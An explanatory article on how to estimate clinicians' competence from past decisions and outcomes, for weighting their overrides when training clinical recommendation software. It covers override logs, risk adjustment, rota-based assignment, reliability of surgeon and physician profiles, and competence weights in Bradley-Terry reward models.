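# Estimating Expert Competence from Past Decisions and Outcomes for Learning Systems

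## What is being estimated, and from which records

Estimating an expert's competence means judging, from past decisions and their outcomes, how reliably that person chooses and carries out the better action in a given kind of case. Health economists and medical statisticians have long done this for physicians and surgeons. The estimate is also useful for learning systems, software that makes recommendations and trains on how people respond to them. When a clinician rejects or modifies a recommendation (an override), the correction becomes training data about what the system should have recommended. Some corrections are good training data, but others come from clinicians who were in a hurry or had never used the drug in question, and a system that gives everyone's corrections equal weight will learn from those too. Its developers therefore need some idea of how far to trust each expert, and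 on which cases.

### Three clinicians, one recommendation

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, illustrate the difficulty with an invented case. Software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers the risk of a hospital stay for heart failure by about 26%, for a 67-year-old patient with heart failure. Three clinicians see the recommendation. Clinician A, an experienced internist, checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. Clinician B, a nurse practitioner two years out of training, knows that the guidelines favour the drug but has never started a patient on it by himself, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. Clinician C, also early in her career, accepts, as she does with 95% of the software's recommendations.

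Only A's response is much evidence about whether this patient should have the drug. B's refusal is mostly evidence about B, and C would probably have accepted a bad recommendation just as readily. A vote count still gives the right answer, two to one for the drug with B as the outlier, but only because of who happened to be on the staff. Singh and colleagues point out that if 35 of a practice's 50 clinicians were like B, a system that counts votes would stop recommending a drug that the evidence supports. Collecting more votes from the same staff would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

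*Learning from Disagreement* is a proposal that grew out of one company's work with such software, and its predictions are still being tested. The example of the three clinicians shows how a count can mislead, but how often that happens in real clinics is an empirical question.

### The record of a decision

The raw material for any estimate is a log of single decisions. In the version that Singh and colleagues propose, each entry holds the state of the patient, the recommendation, the response (accept, modify or reject), the action the clinician actually took, the clinician's identity and the patient's outcome at a later date, such as blood pressure after 30 days or a hospital stay within 90. They add the payment contract, since a referral earns an organisation money under some contracts and costs it money under others. Leaving the contract aside, the log for the three clinicians would look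 like this:

| Entry | Clinician A | Clinician B | Clinician C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Heart failure, age 67 | Heart failure, age 67 | Heart failure, age 67 |
| Recommendation | Start SGLT2 inhibitor | Start SGLT2 inhibitor | Start SGLT2 inhibitor |
| Response | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Action taken | Starts the drug | Refers to cardiology | Starts the drug |
| Later outcome | Added after weeks or months | Added after weeks or months | Added after weeks or months |
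| Reason for the response | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The columns for A and C differ only in the name at the top, so this one entry can't distinguish a considered acceptance from a reflexive one. Only C's long run of acceptances reveals that she accepts by reflex.

The three responses also differ in how informative they are. A modification, say a lower dose of the recommended drug, is the most informative, because it shows that the clinician thought the recommendation was roughly right and which way they would adjust it. A rejection is useful if the log links it to what the clinician did instead, as with B's referral. An acceptance is the least informative, because the log does not record the alternative to which the clinician preferred the recommendation. Singh and colleagues therefore have to assume a default action that the clinician would have taken without advice.

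The most damaging gap in the record is the reason for the override. B might have known something about the patient that wasn't in the chart, disagreed on medical grounds, run out of time, followed a clinic rule or lacked the skill, and the entry would be the same in all five cases. Many hospitals ask clinicians for their reasons, but the answers can be uninformative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overridden alerts from two Saudi hospitals where the software presented a menu of reasons. Physicians selected no reason for 37.7% of the overrides, and for another 43.3% they selected "physician approved override", which only restates that an override took place, so about four in five entries gave no explanation. Physicians typed in their own reason for fewer than 0.5% of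 overrides, and 68% of those entries were strings of meaningless letters.

When records omit clinicians' reasons for overriding alerts, the override rate is still available, but a high rate may reflect the alerts more than the people who dismiss them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of medication alerts. Reviewers in those studies, mostly pharmacists and physicians working from charts and guidelines, judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

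An override rate may also reflect the patients more than the clinicians. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a single type of alert, which warns that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts overall, but 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. This difference doesn't show that rheumatologists are better or worse doctors. Of the 882 overrides, 845 concerned patients with an earlier painkiller of this class on record. Among patients without one, the override rate works out at about 4%. Most of the apparent difference between experts could therefore come from case mix, the difficulty and risk of the cases each of them receives.

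Each entry in the log also records only the result of the action taken, and better software can't supply the result of the alternative. B's patient went to a cardiologist, so nobody will ever observe how that patient would have fared on the drug from the first day. Judging an override therefore requires a comparison with different patients.

### Four quantities that share a name

People who speak of a competent expert may have any of four things in mind, and the log bears on each of them differently.

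Diagnostic skill is the ability to tell cases apart. A skilled clinician ranks patients accurately by risk, but her decisions also depend on her decision threshold, the level of suspicion at which she acts. If two physicians both put a patient's risk of a blood clot at 20%, one who scans above 10% will order a scan, while one who scans only above 30% will not. Even if they are equally skilled, the first will order far more scans and find more clots, but she will also order many more scans that show no clot. Each physician's threshold depends on how bad she considers a missed clot compared with a needless scan, a value judgement on which two excellent physicians can differ. The physician with the lower threshold will look more skilled if they are scored only on how often they catch the disease, and less skilled if they are scored on needless scans.

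Skill in performing an action is distinct from skill in choosing it. In *Diagnosing Expertise*, Currie and MacLeod (2014) built an economic model of physicians that separates diagnosing from performing procedures, and applied it to childbirth. According to the journal version, better surgical skill raises the use of intensive procedures for all patients, because they benefit more from the operation, while better decision making shifts Caesarean sections from low-risk births to high-risk ones. An obstetrician who operates often may therefore be a poor judge of cases or a very good surgeon, and the overall rate of operations is not enough to determine which.

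The same distinction changes how we should assess Clinician B. If he cannot start the drug safely, referral may be the better choice for a patient in his care, even though starting the drug would be better in A's. His decision could be sound even if his ability to carry out the recommendation is low. But because the referral depends on B's ability, a system would be wrong to learn from it that the patient should be referred regardless of who the clinician is.

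A learning system most directly needs the fourth quantity, whether an expert's overrides improve on the algorithm. It is defined as the value of the action taken minus the value of the action recommended, averaged over the cases in which the expert overrode the recommendation. If the average is above zero, the overrides help. The log never contains the value of the recommended action in these cases, but in some settings researchers can supply it from a reference answer.

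Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, scored clinicians' diagnoses of 100 eardrum images against a correct answer for each. Three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents diagnosed the images first without help and three months later with an algorithm's diagnosis on the screen. Without help, the professors got the main diagnosis right 78.7% of the time, the senior residents 65.0% and the junior residents 54.4%. The algorithm was right on 95% of the images. In 104 cases, a clinician's unaided diagnosis differed from the algorithm's, and the clinician then rejected its advice after seeing it. The final diagnosis was correct in 33 of these cases (11 of 26 for professors, 14 of 30 for senior residents and 8 of 48 for junior residents).

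The professors were clearly the best diagnosticians when working alone, yet more than half of their overrides ended in a wrong diagnosis. With the algorithm's help, the senior residents finished ahead of them, at 93.8% against 89.7%. Diagnosing well and knowing when to reject advice appear to be separate abilities, though 26 and 30 overrides are far too few to rank the two groups on the second. The design also favoured the algorithm. Two otologists had labelled the images, and the researchers discarded every image on which they disagreed, which probably removed many of the cases an algorithm gets wrong. The clinicians also saw only still images, so they could not use private information, the things an expert knows about a case that the system's data do not contain. At the bedside, that information may be the best reason to override the algorithm.

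The value of overrides depends on the algorithm as much as on the expert. If retraining stops the algorithm from making the errors a particular professor used to catch, her overrides will lose their value even though she has not changed. An estimate of the value of her overrides can therefore become outdated when the algorithm changes, while an estimate of her diagnostic skill does not.

*Doctor Decision-Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2026) reviews the economic research and concludes that economists understand doctors' decisions better than they used to, but that efforts to use this understanding to improve care are still limited.

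### Why a good outcome does not prove a good decision

A patient's outcome depends on chance as well as on the expert's decision. Yet evaluators often assume that good experts have good outcomes, which is the observation *Diagnosing expertise* starts from. A simple calculation shows how much chance can affect outcomes.

Suppose that 20 in 100 patients like the one above will enter hospital within a year if they do not get the SGLT2 inhibitor (a made-up figure). With the drug, the number falls to about 15 in 100, based on the 26% reduction that Singh and colleagues cite. Given what anyone could know beforehand, starting the drug is the better decision. But if we compare one patient who received the drug with one who did not, the two will have the same outcome about 71% of the time. The treated patient will do better 17% of the time, and the untreated patient 12%. A system that judged the two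 patients' clinicians by a single pair would get no answer most of the time, and when it did get one, it would pick the wrong clinician in roughly two cases out of five.

Scores built purely from outcomes are affected by chance, and Helzner (2026) argues in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that they also ignore what the decision maker knew and wanted at the time. If a laboratory result arrives the day after the prescription and shows that the drug was a mistake, the outcome will count against a clinician who reasoned well from the facts she had. Helzner accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for example that the person has proper incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities. He prefers to check whether a person's choices are consistent by a stated standard of rational choice. This check avoids the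 effect of luck, but someone can be perfectly consistent and still have mistaken beliefs about the drug, which matter more to patients than consistency does.

Outcomes are therefore still needed as an external check, but over many cases. Across thousands of comparable patients, the gap between 15% and 20% would be clear. This depends heavily on the patients being comparable. Singh and colleagues concede that a hospital stay after B's referral might have happened anyway, and that an improvement after A's prescription might come from a diuretic the patient was also taking. If cardiology referrals also go to sicker patients, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

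### Reward models and the parameter beta

The link between judging experts and learning from them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique developers widely use to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. People see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores how good each answer is. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Singh and colleagues apply this idea to the clinic. The patient's case replaces the question, the possible treatments replace the answers, and an override counts as a choice of one treatment over another.

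Nobody observes the scores themselves, so the procedure needs an assumption that ties them to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. With a parameter for the person who chooses, it reads:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β × [R(a) − R(b)])

R(a) and R(b) are the scores of the two actions, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The parameter β (beta) measures how consistently this person chooses the action with the higher score. When β is zero, the person chooses each action with probability one half, because σ(0) = 1/2. As β grows, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring action approaches 1. Many systems leave β out, which amounts to assuming that everyone who gives feedback is equally consistent.

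Suppose that, for a given patient, starting the drug has a score of 2 and referral has a score of 1, a difference of 1. An expert with a beta of 3 will choose the drug with probability σ(3), about 95%, while an expert with a beta of 0.5 will choose it with probability σ(0.5), about 62%, which is not far from the 50% of a coin flip.

In training, the system works backwards from choices to scores. Suppose it starts with even odds that the drug or referral is better by one point. If the expert with a beta of 3 refuses the drug, the odds become about 20 to 1 in favour of referral (e³ is roughly 20). If the expert with a beta of 0.5 refuses it instead, they become about 1.6 to 1. If the first expert accepts the drug and the second refuses it, the odds are about 12 to 1 for the drug, whereas with equal betas the two responses would cancel out. It would take six independent refusals from experts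 with the low beta to offset one acceptance from the expert with the high one. Beta thus acts as a competence weight, which sets the influence of an expert's feedback according to their estimated competence, so the results depend on where that estimate comes from. In Singh and colleagues' scheme, beta rises linearly from a minimum above zero with a clinician's estimated competence in the relevant field of medicine, and the system learns competence and scores together.

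The choices alone do not determine beta. Only the product of beta and the score difference enters the formula, so doubling every score and halving every beta leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The equivalent parameter in Helzner's model has the same limitation. An analyst has to fix the scale of the scores by convention before interpreting beta, and even then it is safest to use beta only to compare people who faced similar choices.

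A single number per person is also crude because, as Liu and colleagues note, the same person may be highly reliable on some kinds of question and much less so on others. People can also disagree because they want different things. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that choices between two options cannot by themselves reveal which types of people are in the pool, and that rankings of three or more options are needed.

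A more basic problem is that the formula has no term for a steady lean towards referral or towards accepting recommendations. A low beta describes someone whose choices are erratic, but Clinician B would refer this patient every time, whereas the formula with a beta of 0.5 predicts that he would start the drug 62% of the time. Clinician C fits no better. A beta of zero, the natural value for someone who exercises no judgement, implies that she accepts half of all recommendations, but she accepts 95%. If the formula were fitted to B's record alone, the best fit would give referral the higher score and B a high beta, which would make the most consistently mistaken clinician in the practice appear to be the most reliable one to learn from.

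## Adjusting outcomes for the difficulty of the cases

Outcomes can provide an outside check that is missing from Clinician B's choices alone, but comparing outcomes will be unfair if the patients he refers to cardiology are sicker than the rest. The usual solution is risk adjustment, which compares an expert's results with those expected for the same recorded cases.

### From predicted risks to a ratio

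An analyst first fits a risk model to the pooled cases of all the experts. The model is usually a logistic regression, a formula that estimates a patient's probability of dying, or of another outcome being studied, from recorded facts such as age, blood pressure and other illnesses. Adding up these probabilities for one expert's patients gives the number of deaths expected if the same patients had received average care. The observed/expected ratio is the actual number of deaths divided by this expected number, so it is above 1 when more patients died than the model predicts.

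Suppose two surgeons have each operated on 100 patients, and the model estimates a 2% risk of death for some patients and a 10% risk for the others.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients (2%) | 80 | 20 |
| High-risk patients (10%) | 20 | 80 |
| Expected deaths | 1.6 + 2.0 = 3.6 | 0.4 + 8.0 = 8.4 |
| Observed deaths | 4 | 7 |
| Crude death rate | 4% | 7% |
| Observed/expected | 1.11 | 0.83 |

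Surgeon A has the lower crude death rate, but after accounting for the patients each surgeon had, A lost slightly more than expected and B lost fewer than expected. With so few deaths, chance could easily produce a gap like this, but the arithmetic is the same for larger numbers.

*Statistical profiling of hospital performance using acute coronary syndrome mortality* (Manda, Gale and colleagues, 2012) applied these steps to 128 hospitals in England and Wales that treated heart attacks and related emergencies. The model used age, blood pressure and heart rate on admission, and the diagnosis at discharge. In about 80% of pairs of one patient who died within 30 days and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died. At one large hospital, 71 of 2,158 patients died and the model predicted about 124 deaths, a ratio of actual to predicted deaths of 0.57. At a small hospital,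 19 of 97 patients died and the model predicted 10 deaths, a ratio of 1.91. Multiplying each ratio by the overall death rate of 10.2% gives adjusted death rates of 5.9% for the large hospital and 19.4% for the small one.

These ratios are generally not comparable between two providers unless their case mix is the same, as Nguyen, Qian and colleagues (2023) warn in *High-Dimensional Fixed Effects Profiling Models and Applications in End-Stage Kidney Disease Patients*, a review of methods for judging dialysis centres. Each ratio compares a provider with average care for that provider's own patients. Suppose that Surgeons A and B were equally good with every kind of patient, and that both lost 4% of low-risk patients and 8% of high-risk ones. A's ratio would be 1.33 (4.8 deaths against 3.6) and B's 0.86 (7.2 against 8.4), only because A sees more low-risk patients, with whom both surgeons do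 worse than average. To compare them directly, an analyst can apply each surgeon's death rates to a common mix of patients. With half low-risk and half high-risk, both come out at 6%. The drawback is that this gives more weight to A's death rate for high-risk patients, which is based on only 20 operations. A learning system would probably do better to keep separate estimates for easy and hard cases.

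The size of the gap between two providers also depends on whether the analyst divides the observed score by the predicted score or subtracts the predicted score from it. *Different Approaches for Case-Mix Adjustment of Patient-Reported Outcomes to Compare Healthcare Providers* (Sibert, Pfaff and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with continence scores after prostate surgery, where higher is better. One centre scores 26 where the model predicts 20, and another scores 37 where it predicts 33. After rescaling to the overall average of 30, the first centre leads by about 5 points with division and 2 with subtraction. A competence weight based on these results would therefore depend on the method, even for the same patients.

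### Severity that nobody recorded

This adjustment assumes that the predicted risks are right. Suppose that Surgeon A's 20 high-risk patients each had a 15% chance of dying, because they were frailer than their records showed. A's expected deaths would rise from 3.6 to 4.6, and the ratio would fall from 1.11 to 0.87, close to B's 0.83. A system that relied on the original ratio would trust A too little because the data lacked a measure of frailty.

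Omissions like this matter because providers often account for only a small part of the differences between patients' results. Ghith, Frølich and Merlo (2017), in *The role of the clinical departments for understanding patient heterogeneity*, studied deaths within a year among Danish and Swedish heart failure patients. The hospital department accounted for roughly 1.5% to 3.5% of the variation in patients' underlying risk. A risk factor missing from the records could outweigh a difference of that size even if it were only somewhat more common in some departments than in others.

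Official models are also fairly coarse. *Case‐Mix Adjustment of Multidimensional Patient‐Reported Outcomes to Assess Hospital Performance* describes the procedure for knee replacements in England, which adjusts for age in ten-year bands, sex, up to 12 long-standing conditions, how long the patient has had symptoms, the patient's own account of their health before surgery, and whether they live alone or needed help with the questionnaire. Such a list records diabetes only as present or absent, regardless of severity. Nguyen and colleagues report that errors in recording patients' other illnesses leave the ratios right on average but make them vary more, and that truly poor providers become harder to detect.

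Chen, Şentürk and colleagues (2021), in *Performance characteristics of profiling methods and the impact of inadequate case-mix adjustment*, measured how leaving patient variables out of a risk model affects the detection of worse providers. They used simulated data, so they knew which providers were truly worse. Each of 200 datasets contained 1,000 providers, of which 2.5% were truly worse and 2.5% truly better. Whether a patient went back into hospital within 30 days depended on the provider and on fifteen patient variables, with a baseline rate of about 27%. They fitted models with all, some or none of these variables and counted how many of the worse providers each model detected. They tested both fixed effects, which give every provider a separate estimate, and random effects, which pull the estimates towards the average.

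With all 15 variables, fixed-effects models detected 62.3% of the worse providers and random-effects models detected 41.2%. With no variables, they detected 25.9% and 1.1%. A fixed-effects model with two of the weaker variables detected 30.4 percentage points fewer than the full model, and one with all ten weaker variables did no better because it still lacked the five that mattered most. Adjusting for many variables therefore helps little if the most important risk factor is missing.

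The drop in these simulations is probably larger than it would be in most real data. In Chen and colleagues' settings, being one standard deviation above the average risk raised a patient's log-odds of readmission (the scale on which logistic regression works) by about 5, while having a truly worse provider raised them by only 0.4 to 1.5. Real patient variables seldom have such strong effects, though the same pattern appeared in further simulations modelled on American dialysis records. The simulations also gave every provider the same mix of patients on average, so they show how an incomplete model hides poor providers but not how much it underrates a good provider who receives the hardest cases.

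### When experts influence the numbers that judge them

In practice, the hardest cases go to particular people. *The unexpected costs of expertise*, a study of newborn care, explains that hospitals typically assign patients by how ill they seem and which physician has the expertise. It therefore relies on sudden surges in demand to study the matching of patients to physicians. A colleague who sends a case to the best surgeon may be acting on information that isn't in the records. That surgeon's patients are then sicker than the records show, and no choice of statistical model will correct for the difference.

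Sending hard cases to the best surgeon can also distort the predicted risks. Suppose that high-risk patients die 10% of the time with an average surgeon and 6% of the time with the best one, who operates on 80% of them. The death rate across all high-risk patients is then 6.8%, and a model that doesn't include the surgeon will use this as the expected risk. For these patients, the best surgeon's ratio of actual to expected deaths becomes 0.88 instead of 0.60, and an average colleague's becomes 1.47 instead of 1. The analyst can at least correct this distortion by estimating the surgeons and the patient risks together, as the fixed-effects method does. The model can then compare high-risk and low-risk patients of the same surgeon, which keeps the surgeon's skill out of the predicted risk.

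Experts also write much of the record. If Surgeon A reclassified 20 low-risk patients as high-risk, A's expected deaths would rise to 5.2 and the ratio would fall to 0.77, better than B's, with the same four deaths. A surgeon who honestly documents every illness would gain in the same way over one who documents less. In the model that Manda and colleagues used, a discharge diagnosis of one serious type of heart attack multiplied the odds of death by 8.6 compared with a diagnosis of chest pain, and the hospitals being assessed submitted the data. But with only age, blood pressure and heart rate, the model still picked out the patient who died 78% of the time, and the hospitals at the top and bottom of the ranking stayed more or less the same. Where that is true, an analyst can drop the codes that are easiest to distort with little effect on the results.

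Another drawback of a discharge diagnosis is that it comes after treatment. Adjusting for anything that happened once the expert took over can excuse the expert's own mistakes. If a surgeon causes a bleed and the model counts bleeding as a risk factor, the patient's expected risk of death rises, and the surgeon is blamed less if the patient dies. Adjusting for a patient's history can cause the same problem if the patient has stayed with one provider for years. In a model of anaemia among dialysis patients that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the strongest risk factor is whether the patient's haemoglobin was outside the target range in the previous year. If the patient was already at the same centre then, the centre may have been partly responsible. The model also adjusts for whether the patient saw a kidney specialist before starting dialysis, which is safer because the current centre had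 no part in that.

It is harder to decide whether to adjust for social disadvantage. Adjusting for it protects clinicians whose patients do worse for reasons outside their control, but *Case-mix Adjustment of Patient Reported Experience Measures (PREMs)* notes that people may take it as permission to give certain groups poorer care. Some analysts leave out race and socioeconomic status for that reason. It may be reasonable to use one model to estimate how much a clinician contributed and another to help a regulator reduce inequality.

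### Results that belong to a team

Even a perfect risk model would not show which expert was responsible for an outcome. *Quantifying Nurse and Physician Clinical Performance for Mechanically Ventilated Patients* (Chesley, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,082 intensive care stays at five hospitals, which involved an average of about 17 nurses and between three and four senior physicians per stay. Patient characteristics explained 12% of the variation in how much patients' severity scores changed between the first and last day in intensive care. Adding the identities of the nurses raised this to 18%, adding those of the physicians instead raised it to 16%, and adding both raised it to 19%.

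Physicians thus appear to account for 4 percentage points if the analyst ignores the nurses, but for only 1 additional point once the model includes them. The other 3 points could be due to either group. Some could also be due to the unit where both groups work, which is missing from the published list of adjustments for these models. Chesley and colleagues caution against using such estimates in quality assessments.

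When staff move between workplaces, it is easier to separate a person's effect on outcomes from the institution's. In *The Distribution of Doctor Quality*, Stoye (2022) followed English cardiologists over 13 years, and 28% of them worked in more than one hospital. If a cardiologist's patients do better than colleagues' patients at each hospital, the hospital is unlikely to be the reason. But the data do not identify junior staff, so Stoye describes the estimates as a blend of medical skill, effort and the ability to manage others.

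Patients also move between providers, so in their work on dialysis, Nguyen and colleagues attribute to each centre only the time a patient spent there. An override log would need a similar rule. When Clinician B refers a patient who enters hospital 80 days later, the log records the admission under B's name, although a cardiologist may have been in charge for most of that time.

### Letting a rota decide

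The strongest remedy for unrecorded severity is to assign patients to experts quasi-randomly, using a rota or a similar rule unrelated to the case. Over enough patients, each expert then receives about the same mix of cases, even counting unrecorded differences in severity.

English hospitals assign heart attack patients to cardiologists in a way that is close to random. Each hospital schedules a senior cardiologist for every shift, and an arriving patient goes to whoever is on duty. Patients do not know the schedule in advance, and cardiologists cannot refuse them. Stoye still compares doctors only within the same hospital and adjusts for the time of treatment, because patients can still differ across hospitals and seasons.

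In Norway, when a family doctor retires or moves away, a computer randomly reassigns the patients to local doctors who have room. Ginja, Riise and colleagues (2025), in *Does Your Doctor Matter?*, compared patients who had shared the old doctor and lived in the same municipality but were assigned to different new ones. They counted each patient under the assigned doctor even if the patient later switched, since people who switch may differ from those who stay. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference between doctors had an effect of 15.7 percentage points on two-year mortality, compared with 12.2 in their earlier version (2022). Even with random assignment, the estimate evidently still depends on the data and methods that researchers choose.

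Researchers also need to check that an assignment really is unrelated to the case. *Variation in Physician Practice Styles within and across Emergency Departments* sets out a typical balance check as a regression run in an unusual direction:

physician's characteristic = constant + time + κ × (patient's characteristics) + hospital + error

The characteristic might be years of experience. If assignment within a hospital is as good as random, a patient's age or illness should not predict the physician's experience, and κ should be close to zero. If sicker patients reliably see more experienced physicians, assignment is not random. Stoye ran a similar check using the average outcomes of the assigned doctor, and found no clinically meaningful relationship between those outcomes and a wider set of patient characteristics.

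In the intensive care study, Chesley and colleagues tested whether patients' severity at the start of ventilation was related to their clinicians' estimated performance. They found no significant relationship for physicians (p = 0.523) or nurses (p = 0.091). The result for nurses is less reassuring, because a weak tendency to assign the sickest patients to the strongest nurses could produce that p-value. Balance checks can also only test recorded characteristics. They are most persuasive when they use characteristics the risk model leaves out, because balance on those makes it more plausible that unrecorded severity is balanced too.

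Much of medicine has no such rota. Patients choose their doctors, doctors refer patients to one another, and different treatments suit different people. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) gives the example of aortic valve replacement, where doctors often prefer surgery for younger patients because these patients will benefit for longer from a durable valve. Doctors who favour surgery and doctors who favour the alternative may therefore see patients of different ages.

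Researchers have found substitutes for random assignment when comparing hospitals. Pruckner and Schober (2025) used a rotation schedule among hospitals in Linz, Austria, and *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (2019) used ambulance companies' differing preferences for hospitals. The Incidental Economist's *Good quasi-randomness is hard to find* objects that the ambulance method addresses only the selection of patients into hospitals, and that hospitals may still differ in other ways that affect outcomes. These comparisons can show which hospital gets better results without showing which of its staff, or what else about it, is responsible.

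Random allocation also prevents hospitals from matching patients to the clinicians best at treating them. Stoye estimates that matching cardiologists within each hospital to the type of heart attack they treat best would have cut deaths over the following year by 8%. A practice could limit this loss by allocating by rota only the cases that any of its clinicians could safely take, but the resulting estimates would be little evidence of how the same clinicians handle difficult cases.

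## How many cases a reliable estimate needs

Random allocation gives experts similar patients only in the long run. Over 100 cases, one expert may happen to get several patients who would have done badly with anyone, while a colleague gets none. Risk adjustment can't remove this luck, because nothing in the records predicts it. Reducing its effect takes more cases, which can mean more than a thousand per expert for uncommon outcomes.

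### The arithmetic of reliability

An expert's measured complication rate has two parts: the rate that the expert would have over an endless run of similar patients, and a chance error that depends on which patients turned up. If the two are unrelated, their variances add up. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between experts:

reliability = between-expert variance / (between-expert variance + within-expert variance / n)

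Here n is the number of cases per expert. The between-expert variance is the square of the true standard deviation between experts. The within-expert variance measures how much outcomes vary across cases handled by the same expert. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, it is roughly p × (1 − p), where p is the overall rate. *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* (Nieser and Harris, 2024) shows that under these assumptions the ratio also equals the correlation between scores from two separate samples of each expert's patients, and the square of the correlation between scores and true quality.

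Suppose that 5% of patients have a complication and that experts' true complication rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so about two-thirds of experts have true rates between 4% and 6%. The within-expert variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and the between-expert variance is 0.01² = 0.0001. With 100 cases per expert, reliability is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.0475 / 100), or about 0.17. It reaches 0.5 at 475 cases per expert (0.0475 / 0.0001) and 0.7, a common benchmark, at about 1,100.

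| Cases per expert | Reliability | An observed 9% shrinks to | Pairs of experts in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 5.7% | 36% |
| 475 | 0.50 | 7.0% | 25% |
| 1,100 | 0.70 | 7.8% | 18% |
| 4,275 | 0.90 | 8.6% | 10% |

The last column gives the chance that, of two experts picked at random, the one with the better score is the worse expert, assuming bell-shaped distributions. A ranking based on 100 cases each is not much better than a coin flip, which would be wrong 50% of the time.

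The third column applies shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate towards the group average, more strongly when data are few. For an expert with complications in 9 of 100 cases, the estimate becomes 5% + 0.17 × (9% − 5%) = 5.7%. Such a large adjustment is reasonable because, among 50 experts who all had a true rate of 5%, about three would reach 9% or more by luck. The estimate is also still imprecise. It was 5%, give or take 1 percentage point, before the first case, and is 5.7%, give or take 0.9, after 100.

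Common decisions need far fewer cases. If half of all patients get a certain drug and the experts' true prescribing rates have a spread of 10 percentage points, 25 cases are enough for a reliability of 0.5. *Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios* (Song, Kannan and colleagues, 2022) analysed insurance claims for 8,788 specialists in five American metropolitan areas, leaving out anyone with fewer than 10 patients for a given measure. Cardiologists were scored on the share of their heart patients who took a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and these scores had an average reliability of 0.79 to 0.88, depending on the area. A learning system can therefore estimate fairly quickly how often an expert accepts its advice, but it needs many more cases to estimate how that expert's patients fare.

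Scores for overrides can be just as unreliable, because overrides are few. In the eardrum study by Yi and colleagues, the professors averaged about nine each. Even if the true spread in success rates were 10 percentage points, nine overrides would give a reliability of only about 0.26.

### Surgeons' published death rates

In June 2013, the National Health Service in England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, calculated how likely these figures were to identify a surgeon with an unusually high death rate. Using the reported caseloads and death rates for each of six kinds of operation, they worked out how often a surgeon whose true death rate was two to five times the average would have a recorded rate above the upper 95% limit for an average surgeon.

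For colon cancer surgery, the median surgeon had 55 cases in three years, and 3% of patients died within 90 days. A surgeon with a true death rate of 9% would have exceeded the limit for an acceptable result only about 20% of the time. Detecting 90% of such surgeons would take more than 200 cases each. In thyroid surgery, where 0.08% of patients died in hospital, a surgeon would probably not do enough operations in a whole career to give a good chance of detecting a death rate even five times as high. The official results rated all but one surgeon acceptable across the six types of operation. Because the results had so little power to detect poor performance, an acceptable rating is weak evidence of competence.

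The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) describes a study of how many English surgeons do enough operations for their death rates to reveal poor performance. With three years of data, about three-quarters had done enough hip fracture or heart operations, but only 17% had done enough bowel cancer operations and 9% enough operations on the gullet or stomach.

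These studies looked for surgeons who are very far from average. A learning system would have a harder task, because setting competence weights would require it to separate experts who differ by a point or two.

### Physicians in the wrong category

American insurers have charged patients less for visiting physicians whom they label as low-cost. Cost is not competence, but these labels depend on the same arithmetic as estimates of competence. Adams, Mehrotra and colleagues (2010), in *Physician Cost Profiling*, combined two years of claims from four Massachusetts health plans and used commercial software to group them into episodes of care. The median reliability of physicians' cost scores ranged from 0.05 for vascular surgeons to 0.79 for gastroenterologists and for ear, nose and throat specialists, and 59% of physicians had scores with a reliability below 0.7. Adams and colleagues estimated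 that if a plan labelled the cheapest quarter of physicians as "lower cost", it would put 22% of physicians in the wrong category. Giving the label to a random quarter would misclassify 37.5%, if a quarter truly deserved it.

*Incorporating statistical uncertainty in the use of physician cost profiles* (Adams, McGlynn and colleagues, 2010) uses claims from the same plans and years to compare two ways of labelling 8,689 physicians with at least 30 episodes each. One labels the most expensive and cheapest quarters, and the other labels physicians whose costs differ significantly from the average for their specialty. The methods gave different labels to 29.5% of physicians. Of the 2,184 in the most expensive quarter, 1,030 were significantly more expensive than average. Among 59 vascular surgeons, three differed significantly from the average in either direction, about as many as chance would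 produce if they all cost the same. The quarter rule would label about half of them as expensive or cheap.

*Is Physician Cost Profiling Ready for Prime Time?* (Mehrotra, Adams and colleagues, 2010) reports that reliability had no clear link to the number of episodes. The formula allows for this, since n is only one of its three inputs. Cardiologists' episodes cost $2,300 on average with a standard deviation of $13,322, so one or two very expensive patients can dominate a score. Chance may not be the main problem, because using a different rule to decide which physician was responsible for an episode would have moved between 17% and 61% of physicians to another category.

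### Why reliability figures differ

The worked example assumed that the true spread between experts was known, but an analyst usually has to estimate it. One way is to subtract the expected noise from the observed variance. With 100 cases per expert, measured rates would have a variance of 5.75 squared percentage points, of which 4.75 would be noise and 1 would be real. But with only 50 experts, the observed variance would be uncertain by about 1.2. A single practice could hardly distinguish a true spread of one point from no spread, so it would need to use an estimate from a larger group.

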